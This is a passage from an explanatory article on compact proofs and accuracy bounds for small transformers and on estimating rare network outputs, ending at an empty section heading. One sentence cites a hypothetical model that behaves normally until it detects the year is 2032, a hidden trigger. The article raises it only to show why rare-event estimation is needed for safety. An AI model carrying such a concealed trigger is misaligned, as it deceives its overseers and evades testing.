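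In this model, the smallest gaps that avoid errors are typically between 1 and 5, and relying on them leaves out about 6.9% of sequences. Finding them can take a lot of computation, and a naive search can take even more than brute force. The proof contains only a table of gaps and the check that each one works, not the search. The theorem holds for any table of gaps, so a poor choice lowers the bound without making it false.

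### Separating attention from its effects

Pairing one token's attention score with another token's OV row discards information. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studies what a proof can still achieve after such a loss. It finds the exact worst case for the attention-weighted average when a verifier has only a lower and an upper bound on each attention score.

In the worst case, every score is at one end of its interval. Raising a token's score raises the average if the token's value is above the average, and lowers it if the value is below. If high values are harmful, the worst arrangement gives the tokens with the highest values their highest scores and the rest their lowest. Once the tokens are sorted by value, the only unknown is where to switch from high scores to low ones. For four tokens, this leaves at most five of the 16 combinations of high and low scores to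 check.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that this is the tightest valid bound that intervals alone can give. A tighter bound requires knowing how the scores vary together, or how a token's score relates to its value. The cubic proof uses the relation between score and value, because it keeps each competitor's score together with its OV row. The sub-cubic proofs drop that relation to reduce the number of cases.

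### The mean-plus-difference step

The direct path creates a similar problem. Its effect depends on the query token and the wrong answer, while the effect of copying the maximum depends on the maximum and the wrong answer. Adding the two effects exactly requires considering $64^3 = 262{,}144$ combinations of query token, wrong answer and maximum, which exceeds the quadratic limit.

The following made-up table has two query tokens, two maxima and two wrong answers, A and B. Each entry is how much one part of the model raises the wrong answer's logit relative to the right answer's.

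| Part of the model | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, query token 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Direct path, query token 2 | 5 | −5 |
| Attention head, maximum 1 | −7 | −1 |
| Attention head, maximum 2 | −8 | −2 |

The true worst case is query token 2 with maximum 1, where A gets $5-7=-2$. Every total is negative, so the model always answers correctly.

The simplest shortcut takes the worst entry for each part separately. These entries are 5 for the direct path and −1 for the head, which total +4. The proof then fails because it has added a push towards A to a result for B.

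The mean-plus-difference step corrects most of this error:

1. Average the direct path over the query tokens. The result is 4.5 for A and −4 for B.
2. Add these averages to the head's entries. Maximum 1 gives −2.5 and −5, and maximum 2 gives −3.5 and −6. The worst is −2.5.
3. Find the largest amount by which a direct-path entry exceeds its average. This is 1, for query token 1 and answer B.
4. Add the two worst cases: $-2.5+1=-1.5$.

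The result is slightly worse than the true value of −2, but it is negative, so the proof succeeds. In symbols, if $f_{qr}$ is the direct path's effect, $\bar f_r$ its average over query tokens and $h_{mr}$ the head's effect, then

$$\max_{q,m,r}\,(f_{qr}+h_{mr})\;\le\;\max_{m,r}\,(\bar f_r+h_{mr})+\max_{q,r}\,(f_{qr}-\bar f_r)$$

Each maximum on the right covers combinations of only two tokens. The inequality holds for any table, but it gives a good bound only if the direct path varies little with the query token. This is true of the max-of-4 models, whose direct path mostly favours large numbers whatever the query token is. The proofs use the same step for attention, which also varies little with the query token.

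This step raises the average sub-cubic bound from 0.349 to 0.702. The model is the same, and the computation is still of order $v^2k^2+v^2d$, so the improvement comes entirely from using a fact about how the model works.

### A rank-one attention table

Both of those bounds still require the full 64-by-64 QK table, which is the product of four matrices: the query-side embedding, $Q$, $K$ and the key-side embedding. The most compact proofs avoid multiplying them out. They compute the strongest pattern in the table, in which the score rises with the size of the attended token, and bound everything else.

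This is the first proof to use an explanation of how the model finds the maximum. The computation needs only the numbers in the pattern and a limit on the error. Gross told Filan that even this proof doesn't depend on the scores rising in a nearly straight line.

If the error can change the difference between two scores by at most $\eta$, the proof subtracts $\eta$ from every margin. The difficulty is finding a small $\eta$ cheaply. One method, the row-difference bound, uses the fact that for a row of numbers $a$ and a matrix $B$,

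$$\text{spread of } aB \;\le\; \sum_i |a_i|\times(\text{spread of row } i \text{ of } B)$$

where the spread is the largest entry minus the smallest. The bound ignores cancellation. If $a$ is $(1,-1)$ and both rows of $B$ are $(0,2)$, then $aB$ is $(0,0)$ and its spread is 0, but the formula gives $2+2=4$.

Such losses multiply across four matrices. Gross and colleagues first remove the strongest patterns from each matrix, and what remains looks like random noise. The next table compares several bounds on the product of the four remaining matrices in the closely examined model. The scores include the usual division by $\sqrt d$, and the last column divides them by the slope of about 1.2.

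| How the error is measured or bounded | Largest change in a score difference | Equivalent change in token value |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying everything out | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Row-difference bound, with some matrices multiplied first | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Product of the four largest singular values | 7.6 | 6 |
| Row-difference bound, with no matrices multiplied | 17 | 14 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms (root sums of squared entries) | 483 | about 400 |

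The real error is smaller than the effect of changing a token by 1. The row-difference bound loses less than one unit of token value if the proof multiplies some of the matrices first. This version reaches an average bound of 0.675, slightly below 0.702.

Without any multiplication, the same method must allow for about 14 units of error. Adding this to a gap of 3 means the maximum must be at least 17 above every other number. Only about 30% of sequences meet this condition, and the average bound is 0.316. The proof has to assume that errors in the four matrices reinforce one another in the worst possible way, even though the noise in the models hasn't changed.

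### Proved accuracies for four numbers

The 100 sub-cubic proofs pair each of ten ways of handling the attention error with each of five ways of handling the direct path, both with and without the mean-plus-difference step when combining the parts. The table gives the bounds for the main versions, averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Order of the computation | Average accuracy bound |
|---|---|---|
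| Brute force | $v^{k+1}kd$ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | $v^3k^2$ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | $v^2k^2+v^2d$ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic without the mean-plus-difference step | $v^2k^2+v^2d$ | 0.349 |
| Low-rank QK table | $v^2k^2+vd^2+v^2d$ | 0.675 |
| Low-rank QK table, singular values only | $v^2k^2+vd^2+v^2d$ | 0.284 |
| Low-rank QK table, no matrices multiplied | $v^2k^2+vd+v^2d$ | 0.316 |
| Low-rank direct path | $v^2k^2+vd+v^2d$ | 0.633 |
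| Low-rank direct path, singular values only | $v^2k^2+vd+v^2d$ | 0.0000034 |

The term $v^2d$ remains in every sub-cubic proof because Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to bound the OV circuit without multiplying out its matrices. The strongest pattern in the QK table accounts for nearly all of that table, but the OV circuit has to copy 64 tokens and needs a large entry for each. Handling attention or the direct path more efficiently therefore reduces the work without changing the order of the whole proof's complexity.

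The last bound in the table is effectively vacuous, since it covers only about 57 of the 16,777,216 sequences. These are probably sequences such as [50, 50, 50, 50], which the proof checks separately because they contain no competing tokens. There are 64 such sequences, and in a model with the average threshold, 57 tokens pass the strict copying test, which matches the number of sequences covered. For every other sequence, the limit on the direct path's error is apparently so loose that the hypothetical worst case outweighs the head's bias toward the maximum.

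## What a compact proof costs

Running a max-of-4 model on every sequence takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations, or 140 trillion. The cubic proof takes about $2^{25}$, or 34 million, and the sub-cubic proofs take two to four million. Gross and colleagues obtained these counts by running their code on placeholder arrays, which record only the sizes of the matrices, and adding up the operations each step would need. The counts cover only the work of checking a proof. When a proof uses a singular value decomposition, for example, they include confirming the decomposition but not finding it.

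### Longer sequences and larger vocabularies

Sequences of four numbers hardly need a compact proof, since brute force takes only about a minute, Gross told Filan. But each additional number multiplies that work by more than 64. For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would take $2^{148}$ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is about $2^{70}$ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes $2^{29}$ operations and finishes in under two minutes.

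| Numbers in the sequence | Tokens in the vocabulary | Brute-force operations | Cubic-proof operations | Cubic bound | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | $2^{47}$ | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 | 0.9992 |
| 5 | 64 | $2^{54}$ | $2^{26}$ | 0.941 | 0.9990 |
| 10 | 64 | $2^{86}$ | $2^{28}$ | 0.914 | 0.9988 |
| 20 | 64 | $2^{148}$ | $2^{29}$ | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 128 | $2^{96}$ | $2^{31}$ | 0.882 | 0.9972 |

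Each row averages results from 151 models trained for that length and vocabulary. For lengths above 4, the accuracies in the last column are estimates from importance sampling, which draws some inputs more often than others and corrects for this when averaging.

Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the computation by 8 for the cubic proof and by about 1,000 for brute force. The bound also gets looser as sequences get longer, falling about 5 percentage points short of the true accuracy at length 4 and 11 points short at length 20. This is probably partly because longer sequences are more likely to contain another value close to the maximum.

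A proof that uses no understanding of the model can also be short. Gross told Filan that one can run the model on some of the inputs and count the rest as wrong, so checking half the inputs proves an accuracy of up to 50%. By the operation counts above, this method could check only about one max-of-4 sequence in four million with as many operations as the cubic proof uses. The cubic proof's bound of 0.953 therefore comes almost entirely from the argument that lets one case stand for many sequences.

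### The price in tightness

At length 4, a sub-cubic proof uses 94% fewer operations than the cubic proof, but its bound is 25 percentage points lower.

| Numbers in the sequence | Tokens in the vocabulary | Sub-cubic operations | Sub-cubic bound | Bound without the mean-plus-difference step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 | 0.349 |
| 5 | 64 | $2^{22}$ | 0.705 | 0.405 |
| 10 | 64 | $2^{23}$ | 0.674 | 0.539 |
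| 20 | 64 | $2^{24}$ | 0.561 | 0.486 |
| 10 | 128 | $2^{24}$ | 0.622 | 0.390 |

The trade has little practical value for models this small, because the cubic proof is already quick. It would matter for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, where the cube of the vocabulary size is 125 trillion and the square is 2.5 billion.

The last two columns also show that the same fact about the mechanism improves the bound by different amounts on different domains. The mean-plus-difference step, which uses the fact that the direct path varies little with the query token, doubles the bound at length 4 but adds only 0.075 at length 20.

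### Unexplained dimensionality

Gross and colleagues compare how much understanding the proofs use by measuring what each leaves unexplained. A proof's unexplained dimensionality is the number of free parameters needed to describe the model's behaviour completely, assuming the proof is right about the model's structure. The proof treats some parts of the model as black boxes and looks up their output for every possible input. A black box that takes one of 64 tokens and returns two numbers has 128 free parameters. The proof's total is the sum over its black boxes.

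Brute force treats the whole model as a black box that returns 64 logits for each of $64^4$ sequences, which makes $2^{30}$ parameters. The cubic proof has about $2^{14}$. This is consistent with the size of the tables it looks up, since the three 64-by-64 tables (for QK, OV and the direct path) and two smaller ones for positions have 12,800 entries in total. The basic sub-cubic proofs have about $2^{13}$ parameters, and those that replace only the QK table with its strongest pattern have about $2^{12}$. At length 20, the brute-force count rises to $2^{126}$, while the counts for the compact proofs stay the same.

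Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter, but the number of unexplained dimensions is a poor guide to how tight the bound is. The sub-cubic proofs all have between about $2^{12}$ and $2^{13}$, yet their bounds range from almost zero to 0.702. The measure also counts table entries, which can outnumber the weights that produce them. The cubic proof's tables, for example, have more entries than the 8,320 learned parameters in a max-of-4 model.

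### Why more understanding can go with weaker bounds

The proofs that replace the QK table with its strongest pattern should work better for models in which that pattern is more dominant. Across models, the strongest pattern is on average 620 times as strong as the second strongest, with a standard deviation of 130. For one proof strategy, this ratio accounts for 41% of the variation between models in how much of the true accuracy the proof recovers ($R^2 = 0.41$). On the fitted line, the recovered share is about 2 percentage points higher when the ratio is higher by 100. For the other lengths and vocabularies, $R^2$ is between 0.22 and 0.42. The proof takes the same amount of computation for every model, so the correlation is evidence that a description that fits the weights better gives a tighter bound, although much of the variation has other causes.

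Across all the proofs together, however, more understanding tends to go with a weaker bound. Brute force uses no understanding and has the best bound, while the proofs that use the most have some of the weakest. Gross and colleagues call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, because the trend within each class of proofs reverses when the classes are pooled. A shorter proof has to discard more detail, which nearly always weakens the bound, however good the understanding behind the proof.

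Two explanations can therefore be compared fairly by their bounds only when their proofs take the same amount of compute to check. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, using the bound to measure its accuracy and the compute needed to check the proof to measure its simplicity. Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to obtain proofs and became a way of measuring explanations.

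Scoring both quantities keeps two trivial explanations from scoring well. One is the whole network offered as an explanation of itself, which would pass any ablation test, but the proof would take as much computation as brute force. The other is "it returns the maximum", which is very short, but a proof would still have to establish that these particular weights do so.

### How small errors compound

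The crudest bound on the noise in the QK table is 483, although the real error is at most 0.33. The bound uses the fact that the Frobenius norm of a matrix product can't exceed the product of the matrices' norms. The norms of the four noise matrices are a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10, and they multiply to 1,932. That is 161 times the norm of the actual product, which is about 12.

Random matrices typically behave like this. Each entry of a product is a sum of 32 terms, one for each dimension of the model's vectors. In the worst case, all the terms have the same sign and the total is 32 times the size of one term. With random signs, most of the terms cancel and the total is typically about $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ times the size of one term. A worst-case bound therefore overshoots by a factor of about 5.7 at each multiplication, or about 181 over the three multiplications that join four matrices,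 which is close to the 161 observed. By the same estimate, the bound would overshoot by a factor of 64 at each multiplication in a model whose vectors had 4,096 dimensions.

No real margin could survive an allowance of 483, so the accuracy bound is vacuous even though the noise hardly affects the model.

In the max-of-K models, multiplying some of the matrices together first avoids most of this loss. Gross told Filan that this doesn't work when a nonlinear function sits between the matrices. A proof then has to cover the different ways the function can behave, which takes about as much work as running the model on every input.

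### An MLP that approximates an integral

The max-of-K models avoid this difficulty because they have no MLP. The modular addition models studied by Yip and colleagues have an MLP with 512 neurons, which takes 128-dimensional vectors as input. Running it on all 3,481 pairs takes on the order of $3{,}481 \times 512 \times 128$, or 228 million, operations. Yip and colleagues wanted a check that was linear in the number of weights, which would take on the order of $512 \times 128 + 3{,}481$, or 69,000, operations.

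Their method depends on a regularity in the weights. Each neuron $i$ has a main frequency and an angle $\phi_i$ that determines which inputs it responds to. A second angle determines which outputs it favours, and this is almost exactly $2\phi_i$. For one frequency, with $\omega = 2\pi k/59$ as before, the neurons' contribution to the logit for answer $c$ is roughly proportional to

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2}+\phi_i\right)\right]\cos(\omega c+2\phi_i)$$

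This leaves out the pizza algorithm's factor $|\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)|$, which is the same for every neuron. The sum looks like the area of a row of thin rectangles, with $w_i$ as the width of each rectangle and the rest of the term as its height. With more and more neurons spread evenly around the circle, it would approach

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(\omega c+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)$$

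The right-hand side is highest when $c$ is the correct answer. The question for a proof is how far the real sum can be from this integral, and the team answers it in four steps:

1. Split ReLU into its linear and absolute-value halves. A table can describe the effect of the linear half exactly, so only the absolute-value half needs an error bound.
2. Find how steep the curve can be. The function $h(\phi)=\left|\cos(\omega(a+b)/2+\phi)\right|\cos(\omega c+2\phi)$ never changes by more than 2 per radian, whatever $a$, $b$ and $c$ are.
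3. Bound the error of each rectangle. At a point $x$, the curve differs from its height at $\phi_i$ by at most $2|x-\phi_i|$, so the total error is at most
$$2\sum_i\int_{\text{rectangle }i}|x-\phi_i|\,dx$$
4. Add an allowance for neurons whose output angle isn't exactly $2\phi_i$.

Because the result depends only on the widths and angles, one pass through the neurons covers all 205,379 combinations of two inputs and a possible answer.

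The table gives the errors for the absolute-value part in the main model, as a share of the integral's average size. A bound of 1 would be vacuous, because assuming this part outputs nothing would give the same bound.

| Frequency | Actual error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. If each frequency had 128 rectangles of equal width, each centred on its neuron's angle, the same argument would give a bound of about 0.18. But the trained model's angles are unevenly spaced. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring angles average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Rectangles centred on these angles would be crowded along some stretches of the curve and sparse along others. The two effects partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues don't know an efficient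 way to calculate by how much.

The method also applies to the 100 other models in which each neuron's input and output frequencies match. These models have 358 model-frequency pairs, and in 82% of the pairs the actual errors are all below 0.1. For those pairs, the median proved bound is 47% of the error from assuming that the absolute-value part outputs zero.

These results all concern the error within one layer and are too loose to prove the accuracy of the whole model. For the inputs 50 and 23, with all four frequencies weighted equally, the right answer leads the runner-up by only about a fifth of its own score. An error of half the layer's typical output could put a wrong answer ahead.

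### Work that the operation counts leave out

Gross told Filan that the length of a proof normally excludes the time people spend studying the network. A long investigation can therefore end in a proof that a computer checks in a second. Gross and colleagues also say that any formal verification project takes a lot of work, however simple the task, which is one reason they chose such a simple one.

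Most of the effort and computation in a compact proof goes into bounding the gap between an idealised model and the trained one. Describing the idealised model and calculating its margins takes little of either. When Filan asked how much of a proof deals with "annoying error terms", Gross replied that essentially all of it does. Filan, who had managed research on a later proof for group multiplication, remembered much of that work as tedious.

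Some of this work can be reused. The general arguments for max-of-K hold for any weights, so the team could apply them to all 755 models in the first table without writing a new proof for each. Gross also said that the methods for handling errors carried over unchanged to modular addition and group multiplication. A new task needs a new account of how the model gets the right answer.

### An attempt on a small language model

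*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* aims to remove the hand-written part. It studies TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. A crosscoder is a second, smaller network trained to describe the activity at many layers of the first with one shared set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A general recipe then turns any crosscoder into a proof about its model's performance on a dataset. The domain is that fixed dataset, which is much narrower than the set of all possible token sequences.

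The recipe treats each feature as if it passed through a layer by itself, and bounds the resulting error layer by layer:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the error allowed after layer $l$, $\delta_l$ is the new error from that layer, and $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer could at most double a difference and added a new error of 0.01, the allowed error would be 0.15 after four layers and more than 10,000 after 20.

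The bound is vacuous for the full TinyStories model but not for a single MLP layer. Part of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron, and the strongest accounts for only 30% of the total effect on average. Penalising this overlap while training the crosscoder raised that share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and to 92% with a 25% increase in reconstruction error. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the second layer retained 63% of the crosscoder's performance in that layer, compared with 10% without the penalty. These changes make a tighter proof more likely, but the error still grows from layer to layer.

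The saving in computation is also uncertain. Gross told Filan that checking how features interact would take about as much work as running the model once for every pair of features. With the 1,536 features in this crosscoder, that is about 2.4 million runs, so the proof would take less computation than brute force only if the dataset had more inputs than that. Gross had not yet worked out whether it would save any computation in practice.

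### A limit of proofs or of understanding

Compounding error could mean that researchers don't yet understand the models well enough, or that some true facts about networks have no short proof. Gross gave Filan reasons for both views. He said that whenever he gets stuck shortening a proof, he finds something he had only thought he understood. The integral is one example, because nobody can explain why that arrangement of rectangles works as well as it does.

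His example for the other view is a large set of random high-dimensional vectors. Almost all pairs are nearly perpendicular, but confirming this means computing the dot product of every pair. A much faster method would require either choosing the vectors systematically or solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

The noise in the QK matrices looks more like the second case. A better theory of the max-of-K procedure wouldn't shorten the check, because the noise plays no part in the procedure. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why random errors don't compound.

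One response is to change the network. Gross was advising projects that fine-tune models to suppress noise that has no function. This wouldn't remove interference from other circuits, which are useful elsewhere. He sees no fundamental obstacle to proofs about models that developers are willing to modify to make them easier to prove things about. For models deployed as they are, he expects proofs to do little better than running every input and merging a few that are nearly identical.

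### Typical-case estimates

Another response is to replace the worst-case bound with a typical-case estimate, as Gross and colleagues suggest. The estimate would assume that noise cancels as random numbers do unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Gross told Filan that one could prove things about the structured parts of a network and estimate the rest by sampling or a similar method.

Filan proposed a simple version that computes a few randomly chosen entries of the matrix product and checks that they are small. If one of the 4,096 entries in the max-of-K error table were dangerously large, a check of 50 random entries would miss it almost 99% of the time. The entry would matter only when its query token and attended token appeared together, which happens in about 0.07% of max-of-4 sequences. It would therefore barely affect a claim about the average over inputs, but it could make a claim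 about every input false.

The most developed work on such estimates comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the max-of-K project. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the group reorganised its research in 2025 around outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieved this for MLPs with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve.

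Their method starts with a summary of the input distribution and updates it layer by layer, without running any inputs through the network. The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones describe how neurons vary together, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. Matrix multiplication changes cumulants in a simple way, but each activation function requires an approximation. Tracking more orders gives a better estimate but takes more compute.

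For a network of width $n$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to only $n/\varepsilon^2$, provided that the depth is fixed, the activation functions are polynomials and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method outperformed sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was largest for rare events, but it scales less well with depth than sampling does.

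Rare events are a large part of the motivation. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, a failure that random testing would be very unlikely to find. Hilton's team has tested estimates of the probability of rare outputs on transformers with one to four layers. The long-term plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably low. For now, ARC is running a public contest to improve its estimates for random MLPs.

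The theorems by Wu and colleagues bound the average error over random weights. Training doesn't choose weights at random, so the theorems don't bound the error of a particular trained checkpoint. The max-of-K proofs, by contrast, hold for any weights, including weights chosen to defeat them. Estimates like those of Wu and colleagues also need an input distribution with an exact mathematical description. Max-of-K, board games and simulated physical environments have one, but the text people send to a language model does not.

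## What a proved accuracy bound guarantees

The cubic proof's figure of 0.953 is an average over models, but each guarantee applies to a single checkpoint. Suppose one max-of-4 checkpoint has a bound equal to that average. For four integers drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 63, this checkpoint outputs the maximum with a probability of at least 95.3%. Unlike an estimate from a random sample, this guarantee has no confidence level, and it is true of these weights apart from a question about rounding.

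### Certified and uncertified sequences

The proof leaves about 787,000 sequences (4.7%) uncertified. All of the checkpoint's errors must be among them, because every certified answer is right. But if the checkpoint has the average true accuracy, it still answers about 98% of the uncertified sequences correctly.

Unlike the 95.3% alone, the computation behind it gives information about particular sequences, because it determines which cases pass the check. For example, if every case that covers [12, 50, 7, 31] passes, the model outputs 50 on that sequence. The proof therefore supports an average claim about all 16.8 million sequences and a universal claim about the 16 million certified ones.

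An answer needs only the highest logit to be certified, so neither claim concerns the model's confidence. For example, an answer whose logit is exactly 1 higher than each of the other 63 has a softmax probability of about 4%.

### Other distributions over the same inputs

A user's inputs are rarely uniform. Let $u(x)$ be the probability of sequence $x$ under the uniform distribution, $p(x)$ its probability under the user's, and $W$ the set of sequences the model gets wrong. If no sequence is more than $r$ times as likely as under the uniform distribution, then

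$$\text{error under } p=\sum_{x\in W}p(x)\;\le\; r\sum_{x\in W}u(x)\;\le\;0.047\,r$$

The table applies this rule to several kinds of input.

| Inputs, all equally likely | $r$ | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All sequences | 1 | 95.3% |
| Four different numbers | 1.10 | 94.8% |
| Numbers from 0 to 31 only | 16 | 25% |
| Numbers that never decrease from left to right | 21.9 | 0% |
| Numbers from 0 to 9 only | 1,678 | 0% |

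The guaranteed accuracy falls to zero once $r$ reaches about 21. A brute-force bound of 99.92% would stay above zero until $r$ reached 1,250. The two bounds differ by less than 5 percentage points on uniform inputs, but the tighter one stays above zero for a distribution almost 60 times as skewed.

The rule is crude because $r$ depends only on the most over-represented sequence. Suppose half of a user's sequences are uniform and the other half contain only single digits. Then $r$ is 839 and the rule guarantees nothing. But the model can get at most 787,000 sequences wrong, so its error can't exceed the total probability of the 787,000 sequences this user is most likely to enter. That total is about 52%, so the model's accuracy is at least about 48%.

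### Reweighting separate regions

Knowing where the uncertified sequences are can improve the guarantee. Because the max-of-K proofs bound accuracy region by region, a new distribution changes only the weights in the final sum:

$$\text{accuracy under } p\;\ge\;\sum_R p(R)\,b_R$$

Here $p(R)$ is the probability that an input falls in region $R$, and $b_R$ is the share of that region the proof certifies. The formula requires the new distribution to be uniform within each region that the proof certifies only in part.

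Suppose, for illustration, that every uncertified sequence contains the number just below its maximum, as about 6.1% of all sequences do. The proof would then certify only 23% of those sequences and all of the others.

| Share of the user's inputs in the weak region | Guarantee from the regions | Guarantee from $r$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| 6.1% (uniform) | 95.3% | 95.3% |
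| 50% | 61.6% | 61.6% |

Here the regions help only a user whose inputs mostly fall outside the weak one. Gross and colleagues point out that this approach can bound accuracy under any distribution over valid sequences, including one chosen by an adversary. But unless the proof certifies every valid sequence, an adversary who can choose any of them will choose an uncertified one, and the guaranteed accuracy is 0%.

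### Longer sequences and new tokens

A sequence of five numbers has probability zero under the theorem's distribution, so no finite $r$ covers it, and no region contains it. The bound of 0.884 for sequences of 20 numbers doesn't help either, because it applies to models with different weights.

The same applies to a new token. If a developer added the number 64 to the vocabulary, its embedding might draw all the attention and push the output towards 0. The original computation didn't include that embedding, so its result can't rule this out. The general argument holds for any weights, so the developer could repeat the computation on the enlarged tables to get a new bound.

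Fitting a new task into the old format doesn't guarantee accuracy on that task. A user could find the maximum of three numbers by entering the first one twice, as in [12, 12, 50, 7]. These inputs are valid, but there are only 262,144 of them, fewer than the number of uncertified sequences, so the 95.3% bound alone doesn't rule out failure on every one.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Gross and colleagues leave open a gap between exact and rounded arithmetic. The gap arises because both the models and the computations behind the bounds run in floating point, which rounds the result of each operation. In the usual 32-bit format, representable numbers near 20 are about 0.000002 apart, so adding 0.0000005 to 20 gives 20.

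They do set out what a complete proof would need. Let $\varepsilon$ limit the difference between the bound computed exactly and the bound $b$ that the computer returns. Let $\varepsilon'$ limit the difference between the accuracy of the exact model and that of the model as it runs. Then

$$\text{accuracy of the running model}\;\ge\; b-\varepsilon-\varepsilon'$$

They expect existing formal methods to be able to establish both limits.

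The correction for rounding is probably small. Accuracy is the share of sequences the model answers correctly, so rounding can change it only by changing an answer, which requires two logits to be almost equal. A proof could allow for this by certifying a case only if the right answer's logit exceeds every other logit by more than the largest possible rounding error.

Brute force largely avoids the issue because it tests the running model directly, but its result applies only to the way the arithmetic was carried out in that test. A different processor may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently.

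### Networks that multiply permutations

An accuracy bound concerns a network's behaviour. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) ask whether it can also support an explanation of how the network produces that behaviour. They study networks that multiply permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. Multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other. There are 120 permutations, so a network receives one of 14,400 pairs and must choose the product from 120 candidates.

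Each network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. For inputs $x$ and $y$, the logit for candidate $z$ is

$$f(z)=w(z)+\sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[l_i(x)+r_i(y)\big]$$

where $l_i$, $r_i$, $u_i$ and $w$ are tables of learned numbers.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that such networks use representations, which write each permutation as a matrix so that the product of two matrices represents the product of their permutations. Stander and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each neuron responds to whether the product belongs to a particular set of permutations called a coset, such as the 24 that move object 1 to position 3. If it does, the neuron is inactive. Otherwise, the neuron lowers the logits of the permutations in the coset relative to the rest. *Evaluating Explanations* calls these two earlier explanations mutually inconsistent.

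Wu and colleagues found that individual neurons in all their models fit both descriptions, but neither description fully explained how the neurons combine. In their own account, Wu and colleagues represent the objects as a set of points that each permutation rearranges. They call this set a ρ-set, where ρ is the representation.

In the simplest case there are five points, and the circuit in effect gives each object a height. Let $\sigma=x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ be the rearrangement that remains after comparing candidate $z$ with the inputs. If $z$ is the right answer, $\sigma$ moves nothing. Up to a scale factor, the circuit computes

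$$f(z)=\text{constant}-\sum_i\max\big(0,\;h_i-h_{\sigma(i)}\big)$$

so a candidate loses points for every object that $\sigma$ moves to a lower height. With heights of 0, 1, 3, 4 and 6, the right answer loses nothing. A candidate for which $\sigma$ swaps the objects at heights 3 and 6 loses 3. The smallest loss for any wrong answer is 1, from swapping two objects whose heights differ by 1.

For each pair of inputs, the 120 candidates produce the same 120 rearrangements, and so the same set of scores. Checking one pair is therefore enough to show that the right answer scores 1 higher than the next-best candidate for all 14,400 pairs.

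This algorithm provably gives the right answer for some representations, including the one in this example. Whether a trained network uses it is a separate question. *Math for AI safety* (2026) draws the same distinction for group multiplication in general, and notes that networks trained from different random seeds use different representations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) explains part of this pattern by proving that, in an idealised form of training, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation, meaning one that doesn't split into smaller ones. Because the proof covers idealised training, it doesn't establish what a particular checkpoint computes.

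### Certifying inputs through an idealised model

To connect the explanation to a checkpoint, Wu and colleagues wrote a verifier. It receives the weights and a description that assigns each neuron a representation and a pair of points. It then works as follows:

1. Build an idealised model whose weights follow the explanation exactly.
2. Run it on one pair of inputs to find its margin, the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival.
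3. For each of the 14,400 pairs, bound how far the differences between the two models could reduce that lead.
4. Certify the pair if the margin is larger than this distance.

Suppose the idealised margin is 6. On one pair of inputs, the real network's logit for the right answer is 2 lower than the ideal, and its logit for any wrong answer is at most 3 higher. The margin shrinks by at most 5, so the network must be right. If a wrong answer's logit could be 5 higher, the margin might shrink by 7, and the verifier would not certify the pair.

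Step 3 would take as long as brute force if the verifier compared every candidate's logit. It uses a cheaper limit on the difference in any one logit:

$$\|U-\tilde U\|\,\|a\|+\|\tilde U\|\,\|a-\tilde a\|+\max_z|w(z)-\tilde w(z)|$$

The tilde marks the idealised model, $a$ is the list of the hidden neurons' activities, and the size of the output table $U$ is the length of its longest row. The formula covers all 120 candidates at once but does not account for cancellation between neurons.

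The verifier checks the description by confirming that the proposed points form a valid set and that the neurons' assigned values have the required symmetry. A false description usually produces an idealised model far from the real one. As in the max-of-K proofs, this weakens the bound but leaves it valid, assuming exact arithmetic. The rounding gap exists here too, since Wu and colleagues found that floating-point arithmetic slightly breaks the idealised models' symmetry.

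### Results for 100 models

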